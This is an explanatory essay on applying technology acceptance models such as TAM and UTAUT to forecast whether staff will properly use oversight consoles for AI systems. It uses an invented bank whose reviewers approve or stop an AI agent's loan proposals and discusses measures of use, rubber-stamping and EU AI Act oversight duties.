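# Using technology acceptance models to forecast whether staff will use AI oversight tools

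## The acceptance models and what they were built to predict

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is a theory of why people adopt software. Davis (1989) introduced it in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. Researchers use a short questionnaire to measure how useful a person thinks the software would be in their job and how easy they think it would be to use, then predict whether they will use it mainly from those two beliefs. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) combined eight earlier models into the best known of TAM's several successors, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT).

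Researchers developed these models on office software such as word processors, e-mail and accounting packages. Employers who deploy AI systems now face a similar question about whether staff will use AI oversight tools, the software through which a person monitors, reviews, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does. One kind is the approval prompt, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) pause before a risky step until a person allows or refuses it. Monitoring dashboards chart measures such as a model's error rate or share of unusual inputs after release, and alert someone when a figure drifts. Review queues collect automated decisions, such as refused loans or deleted posts, so that a person can confirm or overturn them.

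An AI oversight tool does no good if the staff ignore it. Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide applications for small loans. Forty reviewers will get a console that shows each decision with its case file and has buttons to approve the decision, correct it or stop the system. Before the launch, the head of operations wants to know whether the reviewers will use it. A ten-minute questionnaire is cheap, and its questions can be copied from the acceptance models. The forecast's usefulness depends a good deal on what those models were built to predict.

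### From reasoned action to TAM

TAM derives from the theory of reasoned action, which the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed in the 1970s to explain deliberate behaviour of any kind. In their account, a person's beliefs about what a behaviour will bring shape their attitude towards it, meaning their positive or negative feelings about performing it. Attitude and social pressure together shape the person's intention to perform the behaviour, and intention shapes what they then do. The social pressure is called the subjective norm, which is the person's impression of whether most people who are important to them think they should perform the behaviour.

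In the theory, attitude is a sum, A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …, where each b is the strength of a belief that the behaviour will have some consequence and each e is how good or bad the person considers that consequence. Intention is a weighted sum of attitude and subjective norm, with weights the researcher estimates from data. A reviewer at the invented bank might believe that opening the full case file before approving a decision will probably catch some mistakes, which she considers good, and will certainly put her behind on her daily target, which she considers bad. Her attitude is the balance of the two. Her subjective norm is what she thinks her supervisor and colleagues expect of her, and it is added separately when calculating intention.

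The algebra does not specify which beliefs matter, so a researcher has to identify them afresh for each behaviour. *Technology Acceptance Model*, a review of the theory's history by Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), reports that this generality was the main complaint among information systems researchers, because none of the variables was specific to technology. Meanwhile, practitioners wrote their own questionnaires, but Davis objected that most had never been validated, so nobody knew how the answers related to actual use.

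Davis's solution was to use the same two beliefs for every system, chosen in advance. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that using a particular system "would enhance his or her job performance". Perceived ease of use is how far the person believes that using it "would be free of effort". The pairing rests on an older idea that people decide whether to act by weighing the benefit they expect against the effort required. Davis also drew on the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to carry out a task.

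In TAM, a system's features affect two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. These beliefs affect the intention to use the system, and intention affects use. Perceived usefulness affects intention directly. Perceived ease of use affects it both directly and through usefulness, since a program that takes less effort leaves more time for the job. Early versions included attitude as a step between belief and intention, but the final version dropped it. Everything else about the system, from screen layout to search speed, is supposed to matter only through the two beliefs. This is a strong simplification, but it makes the model easy to apply because the same short questionnaire works for a spreadsheet and a loan console.

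Each scale is a short list of statements, and respondents rate how far they agree with each one. The statements for perceived usefulness are that the system would speed up tasks, improve job performance, raise productivity, enhance effectiveness, make the job easier and be useful overall. Those for perceived ease of use cover whether the system is easy to learn, easy to direct, clear to interact with, flexible, easy to become skilful with and easy to use overall. Behavioural intention, a person's stated intention to use the system, usually has three statements, which are that the person intends, predicts and plans to use the system within some number of months.

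### Correlations, paths and variance explained

Studies of these models nearly always report their findings as one of three numbers, and five reviewers at the invented bank can illustrate all three. The reviewers rate the console's usefulness at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. After the launch, they use it for 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 hours a week respectively.

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. For these five people r is 0.6, which means the more enthusiastic reviewers tend to use the console more, with some exceptions.

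Variance explained (R²) is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that a model's predictors account for. Without the questionnaire, the bank's best guess for every reviewer would be the average, 3 hours, and the squared errors of that guess add up to 10. The best-fitting straight line through the usefulness scores predicts 1.8 hours for the least convinced reviewer and 4.2 for the most convinced, and its squared errors add up to 6.4. That total is 36 percent smaller, so R² is 0.36. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared.

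That is close to what TAM usually achieves. *Technology Acceptance Model 3 and a Research Agenda on Interventions* (Venkatesh and Bala, 2008) reports that TAM usually explains about 40 percent of the variance in intention and in use. Such a fit is loose. For the invented reviewer who gave the console a 4, the predicted use was 3 hours a week and the actual use was 5. A model with an R² of this size can give a manager some idea of which groups will lag, but it is a poor guide to any one person.

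When a model has several predictors, researchers report a path coefficient for each one. A path coefficient, often written β, is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay constant. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) Suppose the five reviewers also rate the console's ease of use, and these ratings correlate 0.4 with hours of use and 0.5 with the usefulness ratings. The path coefficient for usefulness is then (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.53, and the coefficient for ease of use is (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.13. Most of the correlation between ease of use and hours of use came from the overlap between ease of use and usefulness, so adding ease of use to the model raises R² only from 0.36 to 0.37.

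Diagrams of these models show path coefficients as arrows, which makes them look like causal effects. Researchers take the direction of each arrow from the theory, and they could calculate the coefficients just as well if people came to think a tool useful because they were already using it.

### The two studies of 1989

Davis's paper was mainly about building good measures. He drafted statements from his two definitions, pretested them, and then tried them in two studies with 152 users and four application programs in total. The final scales had six items each, with reliabilities of 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use. These figures are very high, since reliability here means how consistently the items in a scale agree with each other, and its maximum is 1.

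Davis then correlated each scale with use. In one study, how much people said they currently used the program correlated 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. In the other, how much they expected to use it in future correlated 0.85 with usefulness and 0.59 with ease of use. Usefulness had the significantly stronger correlation in both studies. Davis's regressions also suggested that ease of use may affect use largely by making a system seem more useful, which supports TAM's arrow from ease of use to usefulness.

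The 0.85 correlation explains 72 percent of the variance (0.85 squared) in people's predictions of their own use, not in their actual use. A respondent who has just agreed six times that a program would help her at work is likely to add that she expects to use it. The 0.63 correlation has a milder form of the same weakness, since current use was also self-reported. Neither figure shows that a questionnaire filled in today forecasts what people do months from now.

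The other founding study came closer to that. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, followed 107 students who were new to a word processor. After a one-hour introduction, the students answered questions about their intentions, attitudes, subjective norms and the two TAM beliefs. The researchers measured again fourteen weeks later. Intention after the first hour correlated 0.35 with use at fourteen weeks, while intention measured at fourteen weeks correlated 0.63 with use.

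The correlation of 0.35 is the most relevant figure for anyone in the position of the invented bank, because it is the only one of these figures that relates a first impression to later behaviour. It corresponds to about 12 percent of the variance. By the second questionnaire, the students had had the program for a term and knew whether they used it, so their stated intentions could predict their behaviour much more easily.

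The study also compared TAM with the theory of reasoned action, from which TAM was adapted. In the early comparison, TAM explained 47 percent of the variance in intentions and the older theory explained 32 percent. After fourteen weeks, perceived usefulness alone accounted for more than half of the variance in intentions. Perceived ease of use had a small effect that faded with time. Attitude only partly mediated the effects of these two beliefs, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. Subjective norms had no effect.

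That last result probably reflects the setting more than the effect of social pressure in general, because the students were free to choose whether to use a word processor and had no supervisor to please. Their use was again self-reported. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (Szajna, 1996) later tested the revised model on an electronic mail system and measured actual usage.

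### What makes a system seem useful or easy

A manager who learns that staff find a tool useless still doesn't know what to do about it. Venkatesh and Bala repeat a jibe by the information systems scholar Alan Dennis, who imagined that a manager told that technology must be useful and easy to use would probably answer "Duh!" Two extensions of TAM try to explain what leads people to believe that a tool is useful and easy to use.

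TAM2 explains what leads people to believe a system is useful. Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, added social and practical influences on that belief. The social ones are subjective norm and image (the status that using the system brings). The practical ones are job relevance (how far the system applies to one's job), output quality (how well it does the tasks) and result demonstrability (how far one can see the results and tell others about them). They tested the model on 156 people at four organisations, with questionnaires before the system arrived and one and three months after. It accounted for 34 to 52 percent of the variance in intentions to use the system.

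Result demonstrability seems hard to achieve in oversight work. If a reviewer at the invented bank corrects a wrong refusal, the applicant gets a loan, but the reviewer may never hear of it. When she approves a correct decision, nothing visible happens. TAM2 implies that reviewers will see a console as less useful if it never shows them what their corrections achieved, regardless of its actual effect.

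TAM3 does the same for ease of use. Venkatesh and Bala combined TAM2 with an earlier account by Venkatesh, in which people start from general "anchors" and adjust them with experience. The anchors are computer self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to do a job with a computer), computer anxiety, computer playfulness, and perceptions of external control (the belief that resources and support are available). The adjustments depend on how enjoyable the particular system turns out to be and how much effort it objectively takes. Venkatesh and Bala also proposed that the sources of perceived usefulness do not affect perceived ease of use, or vice versa.

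If the anchoring account is right, reviewers who have never used the console can only answer survey questions about its ease of use from their general feelings about computers. A survey before launch would then measure those feelings more than the tool's ease of use. An hour of hands-on training before the survey, as the students had in 1989, should help somewhat.

### UTAUT, step by step

By the early 2000s, researchers studying acceptance had too many theories to choose from. Venkatesh and colleagues counted eight major ones, with 32 constructs among them (a construct is a concept, such as "usefulness", that a questionnaire measures through several items). They included the theory of reasoned action and TAM. The theory of planned behaviour, Ajzen's revision of the theory of reasoned action, adds perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of how easy or hard the behaviour would be.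 A hybrid model combined the theory of planned behaviour with TAM. The motivational model separates using a system for its rewards from using it for enjoyment. The remaining three were a model of PC use, innovation diffusion theory, which came from sociology, and Bandura's social cognitive theory.

They first tested all eight models on the same 215 employees at four organisations, each of which was introducing a new system: an online meeting manager, a database of industry standards, a portfolio analyser or an accounting system. Staff could choose whether to use the meeting manager and the database, but the other two were compulsory. Everyone filled in the questionnaire after training, then again one month and three months after the system was introduced. Hours of use over the six months came from system logs rather than people's own reports. To exclude idle time, the systems logged people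 off after 5 to 15 minutes without activity.

Seven constructs appeared to have a direct effect on intention or use in at least one model, and Venkatesh and colleagues kept four. They dropped attitude, meaning how much people like the system, because it mattered only in models that left out people's expectations about performance or effort. They also dropped self-efficacy and anxiety because both seem to work by changing how hard people expect the system to be.

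The remaining four constructs are broader versions of ones the older models already measured. Performance expectancy combines TAM's perceived usefulness with four near-synonyms from other theories. Effort expectancy includes perceived ease of use. Social influence covers subjective norm and image, and facilitating conditions cover support, resources and how well the system fits the way a person works.

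| Determinant | What it measures | Acts on | Effect is stronger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | How far a person believes the system will help him or her do better at the job | Intention | Men, younger workers |
| Effort expectancy | How easy a person believes the system is to use | Intention | Women, older workers, people new to the system |
| Social influence | How far a person believes that people who matter to them think they should use the system | Intention | Women, older workers, people new to the system, mandated use |
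| Facilitating conditions | How far a person believes that training, support and equipment are in place | Use | Older workers with more experience of the system |

Performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence predict intention. Intention and facilitating conditions then predict use. People who expect no help with a tool also expect it to be hard to use, so effort expectancy already captures the influence of facilitating conditions on intention. Facilitating conditions still predict use because someone who intends to use a tool may lack a login. A reviewer at the invented bank may intend to check case files and find that the console can't open half of them.

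The right-hand column of the table lists the effects of moderators, which are variables that change how strongly one thing affects another. UTAUT has four: gender, age, experience with the system, and voluntariness, or how free people feel to decline. The effect of experience is the easiest to see. Without moderators in the model, the path coefficient from effort expectancy to intention was 0.20 just after training and 0.08 a month later, when it was too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient for performance expectancy rose from 0.46 to 0.57 over the same month. Once people have learned a system, its ease of use matters little to them, but they still care whether it helps.

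Gender and age are harder to interpret. Venkatesh and colleagues attributed the gender differences to socialised roles rather than biology, and accepted that such roles can change. Their data came from a few hundred employees more than twenty years ago. It would be rash to assume that the pattern in the table, with young men responding to usefulness and older women to ease of use, holds for a review team today.

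The moderators also act in combination. The full model includes a term that multiplies social influence by gender, age, voluntariness and experience, and the often-quoted figure of 70 percent of the variance in intention depends on terms like this. In a team of forty reviewers, some combinations of these moderators would include hardly anyone.

UTAUT2, a 2012 extension, moves the model from employees to consumers and adds enjoyment, value for money and habit. Of these, only habit is obviously relevant to people who click through approval prompts all day. Benbasat and Barki had already complained in *Quo vadis TAM?* (2007) of "theoretical chaos and confusion", with so many versions of TAM that nobody could tell which was the accepted one.

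### Assumptions built into the models

The core of the acceptance models has changed little across versions since 1989. It includes four assumptions that were reasonable for a word processor, but each becomes doubtful when the software is meant to oversee an AI system.

Acceptance models assume that users can choose whether to use a system, because they treat beliefs as shaping intentions and intentions as shaping behaviour. Venkatesh and colleagues noted that most tests of the eight models, and all four earlier studies comparing them, involved voluntary use, and they warned against applying the results to compulsory systems. UTAUT partly accounts for mandated use, meaning use that an employer or a law requires, through its voluntariness moderator. But a reviewer whose contract requires her to use a system may say "I intend to use the system" to report a plan or only to acknowledge the requirement.

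*The user benefits.* Perceived usefulness and performance expectancy both concern the respondent's own job performance. One of UTAUT's four items for performance expectancy is about whether using the system will improve the person's chances of getting a raise. An oversight tool mostly protects other people. At the invented bank, a careful review benefits a loan applicant who would have been wrongly refused, or the bank's shareholders, while the reviewer spends the extra time. She could think the console is worthwhile and still truthfully score it low on every item, because it slows her down.

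All of these models treat intention as the main determinant of behaviour, which seems reasonable for a program people can open whenever they like. But even for such a program, students' intentions in the first hour only modestly predicted their use by the end of term in the 1989 study. Oversight tools add further obstacles. Some are needed only when a particular event occurs, so a person can sincerely intend to use a stop button and go a year without needing to. Others compete with a workload the person doesn't set, so a reviewer who means to read every file may find by the second week that she has ninety seconds for each.

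The acceptance models assume that more use is better. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* starts from the point that computer systems can't improve an organisation's performance if people don't use them. This is true, and it led researchers to focus on predicting use and leave its results for later. Venkatesh and colleagues measured use as time on the system, and listed its effects on the organisation among the questions for future research. Hours of use are a tolerable proxy for the value of a word processor, but they can mislead when the software is an oversight tool. In the invented bank, a reviewer who has the console open all day and approves every decision within three seconds would count among its heaviest users. Another reviewer might open it for an hour, read a dozen doubtful cases properly and overturn two, yet the same logs would suggest that this person had not really accepted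 the technology.

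## Defining what counts as using an oversight tool

The head of operations at the hypothetical bank has to define use before anyone can forecast it. Hours in the console don't separate careful reviewers from careless ones, though they would be the easiest definition.

The example needs more detail from here on. Suppose the bank has replaced its plan for forty reviewers with a larger one. An AI agent now handles small personal loans from application to repayment and proposes actions as it goes, such as refusing an application, lowering a credit limit or paying out money. None of these takes effect until one of 200 reviewers approves it in the console, where the reviewer can also stop it. The agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, so each reviewer decides about 50, or two or three per working day, alongside other work. Suppose also that 2 percent of the proposals, 200 a month, are faulty. (A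 real bank wouldn't know this figure before launch, and might not know it afterwards.)

### Five levels of use

"Using the console" could mean at least five things. The last column of the table gives invented results for the first month.

| Level | What a log can record | What a log leaves out | Invented first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | The reviewer has an account with the right permissions | Whether the reviewer knows what it is for | 200 of 200 reviewers |
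| Opened | Log-ins and length of sessions | Whether anyone is looking at the screen | 188 of 200 reviewers |
| Attended to | Which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the reviewer read and understood them | Case file opened for 6,100 of 10,000 proposals |
| Acted on | Each approval or stop, with the time | The reason for it | 10,000 decisions, 306 of them stops |
| Acted on correctly | Only the decision, until someone establishes which proposals were faulty | Whether the decision was right | 110 of 200 faulty proposals stopped |

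The head of operations could truthfully report that use of the console stands at 100, 94, 61 or 55 percent, depending on whether "use" means installing the console, opening it, paying attention to a proposal or acting on one. Part of the confusion is that the first two are counted per person and the last two per proposal. A questionnaire item about whether people intend to "use the console" doesn't specify which is meant, and most respondents will probably take it to mean opening it.

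People can also skip a level. The reviewers made 10,000 decisions but opened only 6,100 case files, so they decided 3,900 proposals without looking at the file. Some of those decisions may have been obvious from the summary on the first screen. Others may have been ceremonial use, which satisfies the requirement on record without the checking it is meant to secure. The log entries for an approval after ten minutes of reading and an approval by reflex differ only in their timestamps.

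Those timestamps are better evidence of inattention than of attention. Nobody can read a six-page case file in three seconds, so a three-second approval is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. A four-minute approval is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have spent most of that time on the phone. The bank could therefore use the log to estimate the maximum number of proposals its reviewers attended to, but the true number might be well below that.

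Correctness is harder still to measure, because the bank needs to know which proposals were faulty. It will discover a few of them over time. If a reviewer approves a loan and the borrower stops paying, the bank has a reason to look at the case again, although a reasonable loan can also go bad. But if she approves a wrongful refusal, the applicant goes elsewhere and the bank may never learn that he would have repaid. Instead of waiting, the bank can have a second person recheck a sample, or use planted test cases, which are known faults placed in a reviewer's work to see whether she catches them.

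The bank would also have little evidence about each reviewer. With 200 faulty proposals a month spread among 200 reviewers, each reviewer would see about six in half a year. The bank could then estimate the catch rate of the whole staff fairly well, but hardly that of any individual.

### Why hours and log-ins are thin measures

Information systems researchers faced a similar problem in defining use. In *Reconceptualizing System Usage*, Burton-Jones and Straub (2006) found 14 broad measures of use across 48 articles published between 1977 and 2005, including hours of connection, number of sessions and number of features. Few of the articles explained the choice of measure. Some studies had found that use improves a person's performance, while others had found that it reduces performance or has no effect.

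They defined use more exactly, as a user employing one or more features of a system to perform a task. Use therefore has three elements: the user, the system and the task. A "lean" measure, such as hours of use or a simple yes or no, doesn't distinguish between them. A "rich" measure captures at least one of them specifically, such as how absorbed the user was, how many features she used, or how many parts of the task she did with the system. One of their examples of a lean measure comes from the TAM2 study. UTAUT's logged hours are also a lean measure, though they are more reliable than people's memories.

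Burton-Jones and Straub then tested whether the choice of measure matters. Accounting students had 90 minutes to build a spreadsheet comparing ways of financing a purchase, in an exam worth a tenth of their course grade. Afterwards they reported how long they had worked, how absorbed they had been, and how much they had used the features that support the core of the task, such as those for testing assumptions, which the researchers called the program's deep structure. Independent coders marked the spreadsheets. The analysis covered 171 students.

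Students who used the program for longer tended to get lower marks. Minutes spent had a path coefficient of −0.29 with the mark and explained 8.7 percent of the variance. Absorption alone explained 17.8 percent and deep structure use alone explained 21.8 percent, both with positive coefficients. Together they explained about 26 percent. Minutes spent also had almost no relation to the other measures (the correlation with deep structure use was −0.03), so anyone who recorded only minutes would have learned almost nothing about how the students were working.

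The researchers declined to explain the negative sign, which seems sensible. Perhaps weaker students needed longer. Students did the whole exam on the computer, so a difficult exam would also have increased their time using the program. Time spent in the console would be similarly hard to interpret, since a long session might mean a careful reviewer, a hard case or a slow document viewer. Counting log-ins doesn't help, because someone who logs in five times a day may be thorough or have a bad connection.

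The experiment is limited because the subjects were students doing one task and most of the data on use came from their own reports. To check those reports, the researchers recorded the screens of 46 students and had coders rate what they did, which led to the same conclusions. I don't expect the percentages to carry over to loan reviewers, but a measure of use that can reverse the sign of a result is a poor choice for any outcome that matters.

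Burton-Jones and Straub recommend working backwards from the desired result to the kind of use that would produce it. At the invented bank, the desired result is that faulty proposals don't go through. Suppose many of the faults come from the agent misreading income figures. A reviewer can catch these only by comparing the figure with the payslip. The share of income-based proposals for which she opened the payslip before deciding is therefore a better measure than hours, and the console can log it. Burton-Jones and Straub add that objective records suit measures of the system and the task, while questionnaires may be better for states of mind such as concentration.

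### Effective use, and why more is not better

Burton-Jones and Straub's definition doesn't count the fifth level as use, because they hold that a measure of use should quantify what people do without judging it, and "acted on correctly" is a judgement. That level fits the concept of effective use, which *From Use to Effective Use* (Burton-Jones and Grange, 2013) defines as use that helps people attain the goals they have the system for.

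Their account starts from representation theory, which holds that an information system exists to represent some part of the world that its users need to understand. Effective use has three parts: the user gets to the representation without the interface getting in the way, the representation is faithful to the world, and the user acts on it. A reviewer at the invented bank could fail at any of these points. She may be unable to find the payslip in the menus. She may be shown last year's payslip, so that reading it carefully leads her to the wrong decision. Or she may see the right payslip, notice the mismatch and approve anyway because the queue is long. An acceptance survey might record the menu problem as low effort expectancy, but it has no question about whether the payslip is the right one.

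*Assessing Representation Theory with a Framework for Pursuing Success and Failure*, a later review by Burton-Jones and colleagues, concluded that the merits of representation theory remain unclear because researchers had not tested it systematically enough. In *How Can We Develop Contextualized Theories of Effective Use*, Burton-Jones and Volkoff (2017) moved towards separate theories for different settings, using health records in community care as their case. The bank can use the three parts as a checklist without accepting the whole theory. But it has to decide whose goals count, since a reviewer may want to clear her queue while an applicant wants a fair decision.

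If the goal is to stop faulty proposals and let sound ones through, a reviewer can use the tool more and oversee worse. A reviewer who stops everything logs in daily and presses the console's most important button 50 times a month, but blocks the sound proposals too. The table compares the invented first month with what would have happened if all 200 reviewers had approved everything or stopped everything.

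| What reviewers do | Faulty proposals stopped (of 200) | Sound proposals stopped (of 9,800) | Correct decisions (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 9,800 (98 percent) |
| Stop everything | 200 | 9,800 | 200 (2 percent) |
| Invented first month | 110 | 196 | 9,714 (97.1 percent) |

The share of correct decisions is no better as a single target. Because faults are rare, reviewers who approve everything score higher on it than reviewers who catch more than half of the faults. The bank needs two figures: the share of faulty proposals that reviewers stop (55 percent here) and the share of sound proposals that they stop (2 percent).

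The right balance between missed faults and needless stops depends on how much harm each does. There are 49 sound proposals for every faulty one, so stopping everything is better than approving everything only if a missed fault does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems unlikely for a delayed credit-limit change but could easily be true for a large payment to a fraudster, which is a reason to set separate targets for different kinds of action.

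### What EU law asks of the overseer

A bank in the European Union also has to consider the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include systems used for credit assessment, according to National Law Review. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk.

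The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

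*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who needs her manager's permission before each stop would arguably lack the necessary authority. The bank must also monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but Article 26 contains no such allowance for the duty to assign competent people.

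Most of this concerns what overseers are able to do. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of faults they must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly awkward outcome to forecast, because a reviewer can describe the bias correctly in a training quiz and still approve whatever the agent proposes. The logs in Article 26 come from the AI system, so they might show every action the agent proposed without showing whether a reviewer opened the payslip. A bank that wants to measure attention should have the console record it separately.

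These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before their planned start on 2 August 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already in service before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. If the invented bank launches its agent in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the oversight duties may never apply to it.

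The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans other guidelines on how to comply. For now, a bank has to set its own figure for how much checking is enough.

### Different levels have different causes

A survey of 2,257 employees at a global consulting firm suggests that not all levels of use depend on the same beliefs, so the bank cannot assume that a forecast of log-ins will also predict the other levels. In *Safety First*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) asked whether people used AI tools in their work and measured their psychological safety, the belief that they can ask questions, experiment and make mistakes without being punished. About 56 percent used AI tools.

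Each extra point of psychological safety went with 1.30 times the odds of being a user (95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.49). Odds are the chance of being a user divided by the chance of not being one, so in a group where 56 percent use AI, this corresponds to a rise to about 62 percent. Colleagues in this firm usually differed by less than a full point. One standard deviation was 0.61 points, which corresponds to a rise from 56 to just under 60 percent.

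Among people who already used AI tools, psychological safety did not reliably predict how often they used them (p = 0.13) or how long ago they had started (p = 0.86), which ranged from under a month to over two years. Reich and colleagues conclude that adoption and continued use are distinct processes.

The evidence for that is only suggestive. Employees at one firm reported their own use at a single point in time, and the results for frequency don't rule out a small effect. They were using general AI tools for their own work, so the study provides little evidence about attention to an oversight console and none about correct decisions. Still, it gives the bank a reason not to assume that whatever gets reviewers to log in will also get them to read. Psychological safety might matter again when a reviewer considers pressing the stop button, since she has to contradict the system and may have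 to justify that to an impatient colleague, but the survey didn't test this.

### One console, four kinds of user

People other than the reviewers will also use the console. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) describes oversight as a function that recurs at several levels of an organisation, with each level checking the one below. At the invented bank, reviewers check the agent's proposals, team leaders check how the reviewers are doing, engineers maintain the agent, and a compliance officer checks that the whole arrangement meets the bank's obligations.

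The combination of user, system and task differs among reviewers, team leaders and engineers, so "use" means something different for each. For a reviewer, the outcome to forecast is whether she opens the relevant evidence and then makes the right decision, about 50 times a month. For a team leader, who might open a weekly dashboard of stop rates, it is whether he follows up when one reviewer hasn't stopped anything since spring. An engineer may ignore the console for months and still use it very well if she responds within minutes when an alert arrives, so frequency of use would be a misleading measure for her.

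The compliance officer needs the console's records for his own reports, so it helps him do his job in the sense that perceived usefulness measures. He might give it the highest rating while the reviewers give it a low one. The four also differ in how free they are to decline to use it. A single average would not describe any of them accurately, and it would mostly reflect the reviewers because there are more of them.

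The number of people in each role limits what a survey can show. Suppose the bank has 200 reviewers, ten team leaders, four engineers and one compliance officer. It can get a usable estimate of how the reviewers' questionnaire answers relate to their later behaviour. For the four engineers, any correlation would be close to meaningless, and the bank would learn more by sending them a test alert and timing the response.

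## Choosing a model and its constructs

The invented bank wants to forecast whether a reviewer opens the relevant evidence and then decides correctly, but it still has to choose which beliefs to ask about. TAM and UTAUT are the obvious candidates, and an extended UTAUT adds constructs that someone suspects will matter for a particular tool. Two other theories are worth considering: task-technology fit, which concerns whether a system supplies what a task requires, and normalization process theory, which concerns how a group makes a new way of working routine.

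| Option | Length | What it can show | What it misses in oversight work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 15 statements | Whether people who find the tool useful and easy intend to use it | Colleagues, support and workload |
| UTAUT | 19 statements, plus age, gender, experience and voluntariness | Whether social pressure and support matter as well | What happens between intention and action |
| Extended UTAUT | Three or four more statements per construct | Whether one suspected cause improves the forecast | Much the same as UTAUT, unless the added construct covers it |
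| Task-technology fit | A few questions per task | Which tasks the tool supports badly | Whether people will make the effort |
| Normalization process theory | 23 statements | Whether teams have organised themselves around the tool | Whether their decisions are correct |

A dozen extra statements take each respondent only a couple of minutes, but the bank has few respondents. If all 200 reviewers answer, and performance expectancy correlates 0.5 with how often they later open the payslip, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.60, which is precise enough to be useful. If the bank splits the reviewers into four groups of 50 to see whether the correlation differs between them, each group's interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. Even a large difference between two groups could then be due to chance.

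This is a problem for UTAUT's four moderators. Venkatesh and colleagues wanted a future study to have plenty of people in each of 24 groups: two levels of voluntariness, three of experience, two of gender and at least two of age. The bank has enough reviewers for an average of about eight per group, but most of the groups would be empty. Nobody has experience of the console before launch, and everybody has to use it afterwards. A variable that is the same for everyone can't explain differences between people, so the bank could use only gender and age.

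### How UTAUT reached 70 percent

UTAUT owes much of its reputation to a comparison in the 2003 paper, where it explained about 70 percent of the variance in intention and the eight older models explained between 17 and 53 percent. But Venkatesh and colleagues fitted UTAUT in several ways, and most of those versions explained much less.

| How they fitted the model | Variance in intention explained, first sample (215 people) | Second sample (133 people) |
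|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire, direct effects only | 40–42 percent | 41–42 percent |
| One questionnaire, with interaction terms | 50–52 percent | 51–52 percent |
| Three questionnaires pooled, direct effects only | 31 percent | 36 percent |
| Three questionnaires pooled, with interaction terms | 76 percent | 77 percent |
| The same, adjusted for the number of predictors | 69 percent | 70 percent |

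The top row is closest to what an employer would do. It uses one questionnaire and assumes that each belief affects everyone equally. On the same 215 employees, TAM with subjective norm added explained 36 to 38 percent when use was voluntary and 36 to 41 percent when it was compulsory. UTAUT explained 40 to 42 percent, or 35 to 38 percent after adjusting for its larger number of predictors. For a single survey, UTAUT hardly improves on TAM.

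The next gain comes from interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Suppose one extra point of performance expectancy goes with 0.8 points more intention among the bank's younger reviewers and 0.2 points more among its older ones. A model with only direct effects has to use a single slope, perhaps 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. Adding the product of performance expectancy and age as a term lets the slope vary with age, which reduces the model's errors. The errors also shrink a little when the groups don't really differ, because the extra term can fit chance patterns in the data.

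In the last step, Venkatesh and colleagues treated the three questionnaires from each person as separate observations, which gave 645 cases from 215 people, and added experience as a moderator. Pooling alone reduced the variance explained to 31 percent, probably because the same slopes were fitted to people who were new to a system and people who had used it for three months. Adding the interaction terms raised it to 76 percent. The model then had 41 predictors, 33 of them products of other variables.

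Answers from the same person usually resemble each other, which can make pooled results look more certain than they are. Venkatesh and colleagues checked for this and found that the model's errors for the same person at different times had correlations of 0.13 or less. The pattern of results also held in 50 random subsamples that used each person only once, so the interactions may well be real. The second sample showed a similar pattern, but the researchers re-estimated the coefficients for it. They didn't test whether the equation from the first four organisations could forecast intentions at the other two.

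TAM2 also benefited from pooling the data and adding moderators. With both, it explained 53 percent of the variance, while TAM explained about 35 percent in the single-questionnaire tests. The 53 percent is the older models' best figure in the headline comparison, where UTAUT explained 69 percent. Without pooling and interactions, UTAUT's advantage is a few points at most.

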